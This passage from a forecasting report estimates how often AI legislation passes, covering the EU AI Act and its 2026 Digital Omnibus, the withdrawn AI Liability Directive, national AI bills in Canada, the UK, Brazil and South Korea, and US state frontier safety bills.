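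Parliament and the Council rarely reject a proposal outright. Parliament voted down two in the 2019–2024 term, one on pesticides and one on fishing in the Indian Ocean. Proposals are more likely to get stuck in the Council. A 2016 proposal on coordinating social security was still unfinished in 2024, after the Council had twice refused deals that its own negotiators had reached. Stuck proposals can still pass. The Council blocked a directive on women on company boards for ten years before the institutions agreed on it in 2022.

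### When the Commission withdraws a proposal

The Commission can withdraw a proposal at any time before the Council formally takes a position. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this power in 2015 but required the Commission to justify withdrawals and not to use the power as a veto.

Reh and colleagues studied what made the Commission more likely to withdraw a proposal. They treated each year that a proposal was pending as a separate observation, and the Commission announced a withdrawal in 4.1% of these observations. The proposal's age mattered most, with each additional year raising the odds of withdrawal by about 80%. The odds were also almost five times as high in the first and last years of a Commission's term as in the middle. Withdrawal was more likely when more of the public thought EU membership was a bad thing, and when a proposal dealt with a sensitive national power such as migration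 or budgets. It was less likely for complex proposals and those that attracted press coverage.

Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017) argued instead, in *The imperfect agenda-setter*, that proposals fail because the Commission does not know exactly what Parliament and the Council will accept, and that more uncertainty leads to more failures. Reh and colleagues found only weak support for this in their later data. The distance between the two institutions' positions had a small effect, and they detected no effect from national elections.

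Some withdrawals remove technical proposals that events have made obsolete, so the 11% probably overstates the risk to a major policy proposal. This overstatement was clearer under José Manuel Barroso's second Commission (2010–2014) than under the next one, Jean-Claude Juncker's, which withdrew substantive proposals about as readily as technical ones.

### How long adoption takes

In the 2019–2024 term, legislative files took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding urgent files. Files agreed at first reading averaged 17 months, and those that went to a second reading averaged 39. In the previous term, these averages were 18 and 39 months respectively, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024).

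These averages cover only finished files, which makes adoption look faster than it is. The second-reading average also reflects the election calendar, because almost all of those files were spending programmes that the Commission proposed in 2018 and the institutions finished after the 2019 election. Two years is a reasonable first guess for a new AI proposal, but the estimate should be longer for a broad law or one that will still be under negotiation at the next election.

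### Three proposals about AI

Three EU proposals chiefly about AI have reached an outcome.

| Proposal | Proposed | Outcome | Time to signature or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | Signed 13 June 2024, in force 1 August 2024 | 38 months |
| AI Liability Directive | September 2022 | Withdrawn 6 October 2025 | 36 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | Signed 8 July 2026, in force 27 July 2026 | About 8 months |

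Two of the three proposals became law. Laplace's rule gives an estimated rate of 60%, but the 95% interval, from 19% to 93%, is too wide to rule out much. The evidence is weaker still because the proposals are not independent. The Omnibus only amends other laws, chiefly the AI Act, and would not exist without it.

Two of the three AI proposals were adopted. Adding ten hypothetical proposals, nine of them adopted to match the 90% rate for EU proposals in general, gives a more useful estimate of (2 + 9) ÷ (3 + 10), or 85%. At a 90% adoption rate, at least one of three independent proposals would fail 27% of the time, so these three cases don't show that AI proposals do worse than others.

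The EU proposals are more useful for showing how a proposal's content and dates can change than for setting a starting rate. The first law adopted took 38 months. The second took about 8 months and postponed a large part of the first.

### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It would have banned a few uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). A forecaster reading the proposal in 2021 would therefore not have seen the part of the law that matters most for frontier developers.

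The act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
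| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By 5 December 2026, everything in the table except the two high-risk rows applied.

The Commission had no power to fine providers for breaking the general-purpose model duties in the first year the duties applied, so they weren't enforceable law until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

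The AI Act proposal of April 2021 included high-risk duties for hiring software but had no chapter on general-purpose models. The high-risk duties turned out not to apply to hiring software by the end of 2026, while developers of general-purpose models did face enforceable duties by then. Correctly forecasting that the Act would pass would not have helped a forecaster predict either outcome.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

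The high-risk duties rely on harmonised standards, which turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications a company can build to. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late standards and member states' delay in setting up enforcement authorities as reasons for postponing the duties.

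The regulation postponing the high-risk duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but were still arguing then about the list of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The average time to adoption would have been a poor guide because the August deadline gave the institutions a strong reason to hurry. Non-urgent files agreed at first reading took 20 months on average in the previous term, so a forecaster relying on that figure would have expected the Omnibus to miss the deadline. The missed standards deadlines were a better warning, and the first came sixteen months before the duties were due to begin.

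The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, but the standards bodies were still working on the rest, which is the same warning sign as before the earlier delay. The new dates are fixed in law, so moving them again would take another regulation. If the Commission repeated its 2025 timing, it would propose one around spring 2027. A 20% to 35% chance that the December 2027 date slips again seems a reasonable judgment.

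### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus weakened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk. AI in machinery moved out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law, where the Commission must write matching requirements by August 2028.

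A change to the grace period could matter more. A company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Many systems on sale in 2028 may therefore be exempt, even if the duties begin on time.

Other changes made the law stricter. The Omnibus added a ninth banned practice, "nudification" apps. Providers violate the ban if they design a system to make nudified images, or if the system predictably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The eight earlier bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

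Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the AI Act are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper cuts, so this criticism is evidence that most of the original duties survived. The postponement mainly lowers the chance that the duties will be enforceable by a given date, and only slightly lowers the chance that they will survive.

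### Who can enforce the act

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. Under the Omnibus, the office also supervises most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines.

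National authorities supervise most other systems. The rules requiring member states to appoint them took effect in August 2025, but in July 2026 the Omnibus still described their establishment as delayed. A duty can therefore apply across the EU while a particular country has no authority ready to enforce it. Forecasts about general-purpose models largely avoid this problem because the AI Office doesn't have to wait for national governments.

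Providers of those models also lack harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any and had directed companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code can help a company show that it complies, but doesn't give it the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. This leaves more room for dispute about what the duties require, though the Commission can still enforce them.

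### What the withdrawn directive adds

The AI Act and the Omnibus suggest that, in the EU, a law's content and dates are harder to predict than its adoption. The AI Liability Directive is a counterexample, because the Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in certain cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

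A 90% starting rate was too high for this file by then. The simplest version of Reh and colleagues' model uses only a file's age, the point in the term and the Commission in office. In that version, the chance of withdrawal within the year is below 1% for a new proposal in the middle of a term, and about 8% for a proposal in its third year when a new Commission is writing its first work programme. Both figures assume that the present Commission behaves like Juncker's, the latest in the data.

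The Commission may have withdrawn a larger share of unfinished files in 2025 than the model implies. It withdrew the directive along with 31 other proposals, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025). If all 32 were ordinary files left over from the previous term, they made up between 18% and 27% of the unfinished files, depending on which count of unfinished files is right. The true share is lower if some came from other procedures.

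The directive's own history was a stronger warning. Parliament had suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished. When the Commission announced its plan, the proposal had been pending for 29 months, the lead committee hadn't voted, and the Council had held only preliminary talks. The European Parliament notes that members of the lead committee disagreed in December 2024 about whether the rules were needed.

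The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it foresaw no agreement. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the directive's prospects were already poor. In January 2025 a forecaster could have defended putting the chance of adoption near 50%, although that is easier to see in hindsight.

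The rule about content and dates is safer for files that are further along in the legislative process. In the 2019–2024 term, the Council balked at six deals negotiators had already reached, and five of the six eventually became law. One was a directive on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains, which won enough votes in the Council only after Parliament agreed to narrow its scope. Even at that late stage, adoption was likely but the text could still change.

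Part of the liability package did become law. Alongside the AI liability directive, the Commission had proposed a revised directive on producers' no-fault liability for defective products. The EU published it in November 2024, as the law firm Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* notes. The Commission has said it will consider a new AI liability proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A new proposal would start as a separate file. If it were another directive, member states would have to write it into national law after its adoption, which would further delay anyone relying on it in court.

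## Starting rates in national parliaments

Almost every EU proposal comes from the executive, while every bill in the US Congress formally comes from a member. Most national parliaments consider bills from both sources, and the two kinds have very different chances of becoming law. In Canada, about 64% of government bills become law in the session in which they are introduced, compared with about 2% of private members' bills. It therefore helps a forecaster to find out who introduced an AI bill before reading it.

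### Government bills and private members' bills

| Parliament and period | Who introduced the bills | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1994–2021 | Government | 1,262 | 808 | 64% |
| Canada, since 1994 | Individual members of the House of Commons | 3,224 | 69 | 2.1% |
| UK, 2022–2023 session | Government | 56 | 43 | About 77% |
| UK, 2010–2024 | Individual MPs and peers | 2,516 | 110 | 4.4% |

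The first row combines the figures for both chambers from *Unfinished Business*, Feldman's study of Canadian government bills. Few of the failed bills lost a vote. Most were still waiting for the House of Commons to act when prorogation or dissolution ended the session. Feldman counts these as failures even if the government later reintroduced and passed them, so the rate per proposal is higher than 64%.

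The rate also depends on whether the government has a majority. In Canada, the share of government bills that failed averaged 31% across sessions under majority governments and 49% under minority ones. The starting estimate of a new Canadian government bill's chance of passing should therefore be about 69% under a majority government and 51% under a minority one. Failure rates in individual sessions ranged from 17% to 56%.

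The Canadian figure for private members' bills comes from J-Source's *The Unknowable Country*. The figure includes bills that the House reinstated from an earlier session, so it may count some bills more than once.

The 77% rate for British government bills combines two counts. The Hansard Society (2023), a research group that studies Parliament, found that 34 of the 56 bills the government had introduced were law by that summer's break. Parallel Parliament's *Government Bills of the 2022-23 Session* lists 43 that had become law by the end of the session. Dividing 43 by 56 assumes that ministers introduced no bills after July and that both counts cover the same bills. Here too, an early count would have been too low, since the rate was 43% in May and 61% in July.

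Some of the unfinished bills continued into the next session. One, on data protection, fell at the 2024 election, and a successor became law in 2025. Every British government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, the first debate on a bill's purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*.

*Government Coalitions and Legislative Success Under Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Cheibub, Przeworski and Saiegh, 2004) found that, in democracies around the world, governments get about 80% of their bills passed in parliamentary systems and a little over 60% in presidential ones. The British rate is close to the parliamentary figure, but Canada's 64% is well below it, perhaps partly because Feldman counts a bill as a failure even if the government passes it in a later session. The presidential figure is a better guide to the executive's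 own bills in Brazil and South Korea, which elect presidents. Individual legislators also matter more in those two countries, and the main AI bill in each came from the legislature.

### Which private members' bills succeed

The 4.4% for Britain averages several routes with very different odds. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes a lottery at the start of each session that gives 20 MPs' bills the best chance of a debate. These "ballot bills" made up three quarters of the 110 successes, or about 82. The eleven full sessions between 2010 and 2024 had about 220 ballot places, so roughly 37% of ballot bills succeeded.

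Bills introduced by other routes hardly ever become law. The ten minute rule lets an MP make a ten-minute speech in favour of a new bill, but only five such bills became law in those fourteen years, and only five private members' bills from the House of Lords did. The Institute doesn't say how many bills MPs and peers introduced by each route. If there were 500 ten minute rule bills, the rate would be 1%.

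A private member's bill usually needs the government's support, or at least its consent. The Commons normally debates these bills on only 13 Fridays a session, and opponents can keep talking until time runs out. Ending the debate requires 100 MPs to vote for it, and that many rarely attend on a Friday. If a bill involves new public spending, only a minister can propose the motion to authorise that spending. Government departments also write some of these bills and hand them to MPs who have won a place in the ballot.

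The Canadian record fits this explanation. In the first three years of the Parliament elected in 2011, Conservatives, who were then in government, sponsored 18 of the 20 successful private members' bills from the Commons, according to the Maclean's article *Private members' bills are having a moment in Ottawa*. In J-Source's longer count, opposition MPs sponsored only 21 of the 69 successful bills.

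A bill's sponsor is therefore partly a proxy for the government's position on it. A private member's bill that ministers wrote has chances closer to those of a government bill, and 2% is too high an estimate for one they have said they oppose.

A failed bill can still lead to a law. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill to make "upskirting" a crime, and the government then introduced its own legislation.

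### National bills for general AI laws

The table below shows the status, as of early December 2026, of prominent attempts to pass a general AI law, meaning one that applies across many sectors.

| Bill | Proposed | Sponsor | Outcome | In effect | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | June 2022 | Government | Died January 2025 | Never | Would have reached C$25 million or 5% of global revenue |
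| UK, Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | November 2023, again March 2025 | Individual peer | First version fell in May 2024, second not enacted | Never | Left to later regulations |
| UK, bill on the most powerful models | Promised July 2024 | Government | Not introduced | Never | None drafted |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | May 2023 | President of the Senate | Passed the Senate, still in the Chamber of Deputies | Not yet | Would reach R$50 million per violation |
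| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 2024 | Committee, from 19 bills | Passed December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, with a grace period |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | May 2024 | Government | Passed September 2025 | 10 October 2025 | Prison for harmful deepfakes |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | February 2025 | Government | Passed May 2025 | Fully from 1 September 2025 | None |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Late 2025 | Government | Passed December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Amounts left to the government |

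Three of the four bills that governments introduced became law. Laplace's rule gives an estimated passage rate of 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 28% to 95%, which is too wide for the estimate to add much to the general rates for government bills. Vietnam arguably doesn't belong in the sample, because it is a one-party state whose assembly rarely rejects what the leadership sends it.

### Canada's bill runs out of time

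The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), one of three acts in Canada's Bill C-27, would have set rules for AI systems used in commerce, as the law firm Fasken explains. The other two would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses and created an accompanying tribunal. The Liberal government introduced the bill in June 2022 without a majority in the Commons, so its starting rate was about 51%.

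The Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to the industry committee. The committee was still reviewing it clause by clause on 6 January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. That ended the review, as the law firm Gowling WLG recounts, and the bill lapsed along with every other unfinished government bill.

Parliament was due back on 24 March. The government could have reintroduced the bill, but it would ordinarily have had to go through three readings in each chamber, according to the law firm Blakes (2025). On 23 March, the government called an election for 28 April (Wagner, 2025). This dissolved Parliament, so the old bill could no longer be revived at the stage where it had stopped.

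AIDA is a fair example of a bill that failed because it ran out of time, though that was only the immediate cause. By January 2025 the bill had been before Parliament for almost 31 months and hadn't left its first committee. It still needed a final vote in the Commons and the whole Senate process. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, blames the immediate failure on the prorogation and the political turbulence around it. A forecaster in late 2024 could not have known the prorogation date, but could have seen that a minority government with an election due within a year had little time left, so 51% was far too high by then.

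C-27 also bundled AIDA with a large privacy reform, so a delay to either held up both. Parliament could leave the reform unfinished, which it could not do with a budget.

Two Canadian bills on online harms also died before becoming law: Bill C-36 in 2021, and its replacement, C-63, in the same prorogation as AIDA. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced another online safety bill, C-34, which covers AI chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence.

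C-34 was one of several government measures before the summer break, along with an AI strategy and a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Unlike in 2022, the government put the AI rules and the privacy reform in separate bills, so one can pass without the other.

Because C-34 is a government bill, a forecast that it will pass should start between 51% and 69%. Which end of that range to use depends on how many seats the government holds, which by-elections and defections can change between elections. A forecast that the bill will create enforceable duties should be lower. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group, told The Canadian Press (*Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends on details still to be worked out.

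### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek a law to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

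Pressure for a British AI bill has grown. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with a new system of oversight (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

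The 77% success rate of British government bills applies only to bills that have been introduced. A forecast for a bill that doesn't exist also needs an estimate of whether the government will introduce one, as with ideas that the European Commission hasn't proposed. If the chance of introduction in time were 25% (an invented figure), the chance of a law would be about 19%. Almost all the uncertainty is in the chance of introduction. A promise in a government programme is some evidence of a future bill, but the delay since 2024 shows how weak that evidence can be.

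Individual members have meanwhile introduced their own bills. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI authority in November 2023. His bill passed the House of Lords and had reached the Commons when the 2024 election ended it. He reintroduced it in March 2025. The Lords allows plenty of time for its members' bills but the Commons does not, so a bill that passes the Lords may still be far from becoming law.

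Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

Sobel used the ten minute rule, the route that produced five laws in fourteen years. The Commons listed his bill for a second reading on 13 November, one of the Fridays when opponents can use up the debating time. Even if every signatory had been an MP and had attended, they might not have reached the 100 votes needed to end a debate. With the government opposed, the bill's chance of becoming law is well below 1%. It may be more useful for pressing ministers to act, which is how many MPs use such bills.

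### South Korea reintroduces and merges its bills

In February 2023 a subcommittee of South Korea's National Assembly merged seven AI bills into one. The merged bill went no further and expired when the Assembly's four-year term ended in May 2024.

Members of the next Assembly started again almost at once. By the autumn they had introduced 19 AI bills, which the science and technology committee combined into one. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 of 264 members in favour. This was three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law and twelve days after the Assembly impeached him, but the bill could still pass because both main parties supported it.

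These events give several success rates, depending on what counts as a case:

- One law from 26 bills is 4%.
- Counting each of the 19 merged bills as a success gives 19 of 26, or 73%.
- Counting one combined proposal per Assembly gives 1 of 2, or 50%.
- Counting the idea across both terms gives 1 of 1.

The third rate is the most useful for forecasting whether a country will have an AI law by the end of a parliamentary term. The first understates success, because it counts a merger as 18 failures even though the sponsors got much of what they wanted. The second can overstate success, because the committee could drop a bill's most important duty and still record the bill as part of the final text.

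The act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year and a day after the government published it. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain AI systems and places extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. The implementing decree applies safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as the California and New York laws.

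Fines can reach 30 million won, about $20,000, which is tiny for a company that can afford to train such a model. A company that neglects its safety duties first receives an order to correct the problem, and risks a fine only if it ignores the order. The science ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

This grace period makes enforceability, the third factor in the forecast, hard to score. The law was arguably enforceable from January 2026, because its duties are in effect and it carries a penalty. But the ministry has said it will wait to impose fines, so the first fine would come at least a year after the ministry could legally impose one.

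### Japan, Italy and Vietnam

Japan's AI Promotion Act passed three months after the government sent it to parliament at the end of February 2025. The act sets up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the act contains no fines. It therefore counts as a success when forecasting whether AI bills will pass, but not when forecasting whether developers will face enforceable duties. The lack of penalties may help explain why the act passed so quickly, since companies had little reason to fight it.

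Italy's law took about sixteen months to pass after the Senate received the government's bill. Much of it assigns responsibilities to national agencies and sets principles for fields such as medicine and justice. It makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime, with one to five years in prison, but states that it adds no duties for AI systems and models beyond those in the EU AI Act. A count that treats the two as independent sets of duties on AI developers would largely count the same rules twice.

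Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect less than three months later. Systems already in use generally have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Kazakhstan and Taiwan also passed AI acts in the last two months of 2025. Taiwan's, like Japan's, mostly sets principles and gives tasks to the government.

### Brazil's bill waits in the second chamber

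Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, began with a committee of legal experts. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in his own name. The rate for private members' bills would be too low a starting rate for it, even though it isn't an executive bill, because a chamber's president has far more influence over the agenda than an ordinary member does.

On 10 December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed Bill No. 2338/2023, which sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, and party leaders settled their differences before the committee voted, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record, shows that the Senate archived seven other AI bills the same day because the new text had superseded them.

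One of the seven, PL 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. It never passed the Senate. PL 2338 has passed the Senate and is now waiting in the Chamber.

In May 2025 the Chamber set up a special committee, which normally has 40 plenary sessions to finish but can ask for more (Congresso em Foco). In June 2026 the deputy in charge, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and wanted agreement with the Senate first (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

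*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber in early November. It would require AI developers to pay the owners of copyrighted material, which gives large technology companies a strong reason to seek changes. If the Chamber amends the bill, the Senate has to consider the changes, which explains Motta's interest in a deal beforehand.

The new Congress takes office in February 2027, but the bill should not lapse then, as AIDA did. The Chamber archives most unfinished proposals at the end of a legislature, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. The chance of enactment by the end of 2027 is perhaps 40% to 50%. This is a judgment, weighing the Senate's approval and the leadership's continued interest against two years without a vote in the Chamber.

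Brazil also shows that the number of bills can far exceed the number of separate proposals. The Chamber has attached 37 other bills to PL 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Together with PL 2338 itself and the seven bills that the Senate archived, that makes 45. If PL 2338 became law, a tracker that counted every bill separately could report a passage rate of 2%.

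### Why lists of AI laws can't give a passage rate

Lists of countries with AI laws usually leave out the bills that failed. This creates selection bias, because whether a bill is listed depends on whether it passed, which is the outcome the forecaster wants to estimate. If the table above listed only laws, it would include South Korea, Italy, Japan and Vietnam, and the success rate would be 4 out of 4.

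Adding the three proposals that expired (AIDA, Lord Holmes's first bill and South Korea's merged bill of 2023) lowers the rate to 4 out of 7, or 57%. Adding the British government's promised bill makes it 4 out of 8. These figures still aren't base rates, because the table consists of well-known cases. An obscure bill that dies in committee rarely gets a law firm's briefing or an English translation, so an international list is likely to miss it.

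The bias is probably worse for strict proposals. A government that expects a fight over binding duties may never introduce the bill, as Britain's experience suggests, or may introduce a milder one. The passage rate for introduced bills then overstates the chance that a strict proposal becomes law. A proper calculation would start with every AI bill in a parliament's own database for one completed term, sort the bills by sponsor, and list unfulfilled government promises separately.

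Stanford HAI's AI Index has wider coverage than most lists. It uses the same keyword search for other countries' laws as for its US federal count, translated into each country's language. The 2024 edition searched 128 countries and found 148 laws passed from 2016 through 2023, in 32 countries. The index gives every law equal weight, so Japan's act, which has no penalties, counts as much as South Korea's. Stanford also counts federal bills in the United States, but there is no matching count of proposals for other countries, so the share that became law can't be calculated for them.

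The index can still answer a different question, because it includes the countries with no AI law. By the end of 2023, a quarter of the 128 had passed at least one law that mentions AI. Spread evenly over eight years, that is a chance of about 3.5% a year that a country without such a law passes its first one:

1 − (1 − 32 ÷ 128)^(1/8) ≈ 3.5%

The true rate rose over the period, so a forecast for 2027 should use the most recent years. The forecast would be for a country's first law that *mentions* AI, and most such laws place no duty on a developer.

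## Frontier AI safety bills: how many passed and what was cut from them

Thirteen frontier AI safety proposals in US states reached a final outcome between 2024 and early December 2026. Three became law, in California, New York and Illinois. That is 23%, more than twice the estimated rate for private-sector mandates, though the sample is very small. The laws in California and New York are much weaker than the versions their legislatures first passed.

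### Which bills belong on the list

IAPP's March 2026 chart marks 15 entries as covering frontier models or foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Two have little to do with catastrophic harm. New York's A 768 deals with discrimination by automated systems, and Virginia's HB 713 deals with general disclosures and liability. Illinois's SB 3312 and HB 4799 are versions of one proposal, which became law as SB 315, so 12 proposals remain.

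California's SB 1047 also failed, in 2024, before the period the chart covers. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists New York's S 10373 and S 10456 as failed. Both would have strengthened the state's new frontier law.

| State | Proposal | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | Passed in 2024, vetoed |
| California | SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 |
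| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| New York | S 10373, outside checks on developers | Failed |
| New York | S 10456, minimum standards for safety plans | Failed |
| Illinois | AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315, SB 3312, HB 4799) | Enacted July 2026 |
| Illinois | HB 3506 | Failed |
| Illinois | SB 3261 and HB 4705 | Failed |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Enacted, with a minor frontier duty |
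| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Not enacted |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Not enacted |
| Utah | HB 286 | Not enacted |
| Vermont | HB 341 | Not enacted |
| Massachusetts | S 2630, later part of S 3228 | Passed the Senate, pending |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Pending |

We infer that the frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont failed. *Regulating the Frontier*, published in late October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, names only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier oversight laws, and the other four legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then. One of them could have passed its bill after removing the frontier section, but we would still count that as a failure.

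The count depends as much on whether related bills are merged as on which bills are included. Steptoe lists the RAISE Act and its 2026 amendment as two enacted bills, so counting by bill number would give New York two frontier laws. Steptoe also lists a Virginia law, HB 797, under restrictions on developers, although it only requires a commission to study whether independent organisations should verify AI models.

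### New Jersey has not passed a frontier safety law

In late May 2026, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* listed California and New York as the states that had passed AI safety laws, with Illinois about to become the third. The caption of the article's map wrongly adds New Jersey to the states that had already passed them.

New Jersey's records agree with the text. A bill requiring certain AI developers to disclose information to the attorney general reached the Assembly only on 15 June, after the date on the map, and went to a committee, according to LegiScan's *NJ A5275* (2026). Its Senate companion is also in committee, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4446* (2026). Another New Jersey bill, from January, would require safety tests, but it would apply to any company that sells or uses AI, according to BillTrack50. Seewald (2026) reported in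 *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* that a first-term legislator was still trying in October to get the state to adopt new safeguards.

The caption may have confused New Jersey with Illinois. Another possible source of the error is a nonbinding resolution New Jersey adopted, which urges AI companies to make voluntary commitments to protect whistleblowers. The Cato Institute lists that resolution among state actions on AI.

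### How often the proposals passed

| What the count covers | Laws | Cases | Observed rate | Laplace estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided proposals | 3 | 13 | 23% | 27% | 8% to 51% |
| The same, with Connecticut as a success | 4 | 13 | 31% | 33% | 13% to 58% |
| Decided proposals plus four doubtful cases | 3 | 17 | 18% | 21% | 6% to 41% |
| States with a decided outcome | 3 | 8 | 38% | 40% | 14% to 70% |

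Four of the bills are debatable as frontier safety bills. All four failed, and including them lowers the estimate by only six points. Three are New York bills that would have licensed advanced AI systems, required companies to file policies for scaling up AI safely, and made developers strictly liable for certain injuries. The fourth, Illinois's SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published a safety plan and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

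The last row applies to questions about a state, such as whether a legislature that takes up frontier AI safety will eventually pass a bill. It doesn't apply to a state with no frontier AI safety bill. Across all 50 states, three enacted a frontier law in three years, or about 2% of states a year.

These rates are probably a little high, because the IAPP removes old failed bills from its chart but leaves old laws on it. Few failed bills seem to be missing, at least for 2025. In Gluck and colleagues' chart of that year's bills, 2.9% of the entries concern frontier and foundation models. If the smallest share, 0.4%, represents one entry, the chart has about 240 entries, seven of them about these models. The list above has five or six proposals from 2025. Adding three missing failed bills would lower the observed rate from 23% to 19%.

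Legislators copied one another's text, and the same few companies lobbied on most of the bills. The proposals therefore aren't independent either, and the real uncertainty is wider than the intervals show.

Frontier safety bills may not pass more easily than other bills. Nine of the 13 decided proposals came from California, New York, Illinois and Utah. If each had passed at its state's general rate in van Erven's data, the expected number of laws would be 1.7. Three became law, and chance alone would produce three or more about a quarter of the time. So the evidence supports using the state's general rate as the starting estimate for a frontier bill too, perhaps with a modest increase.

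### What the main bills required

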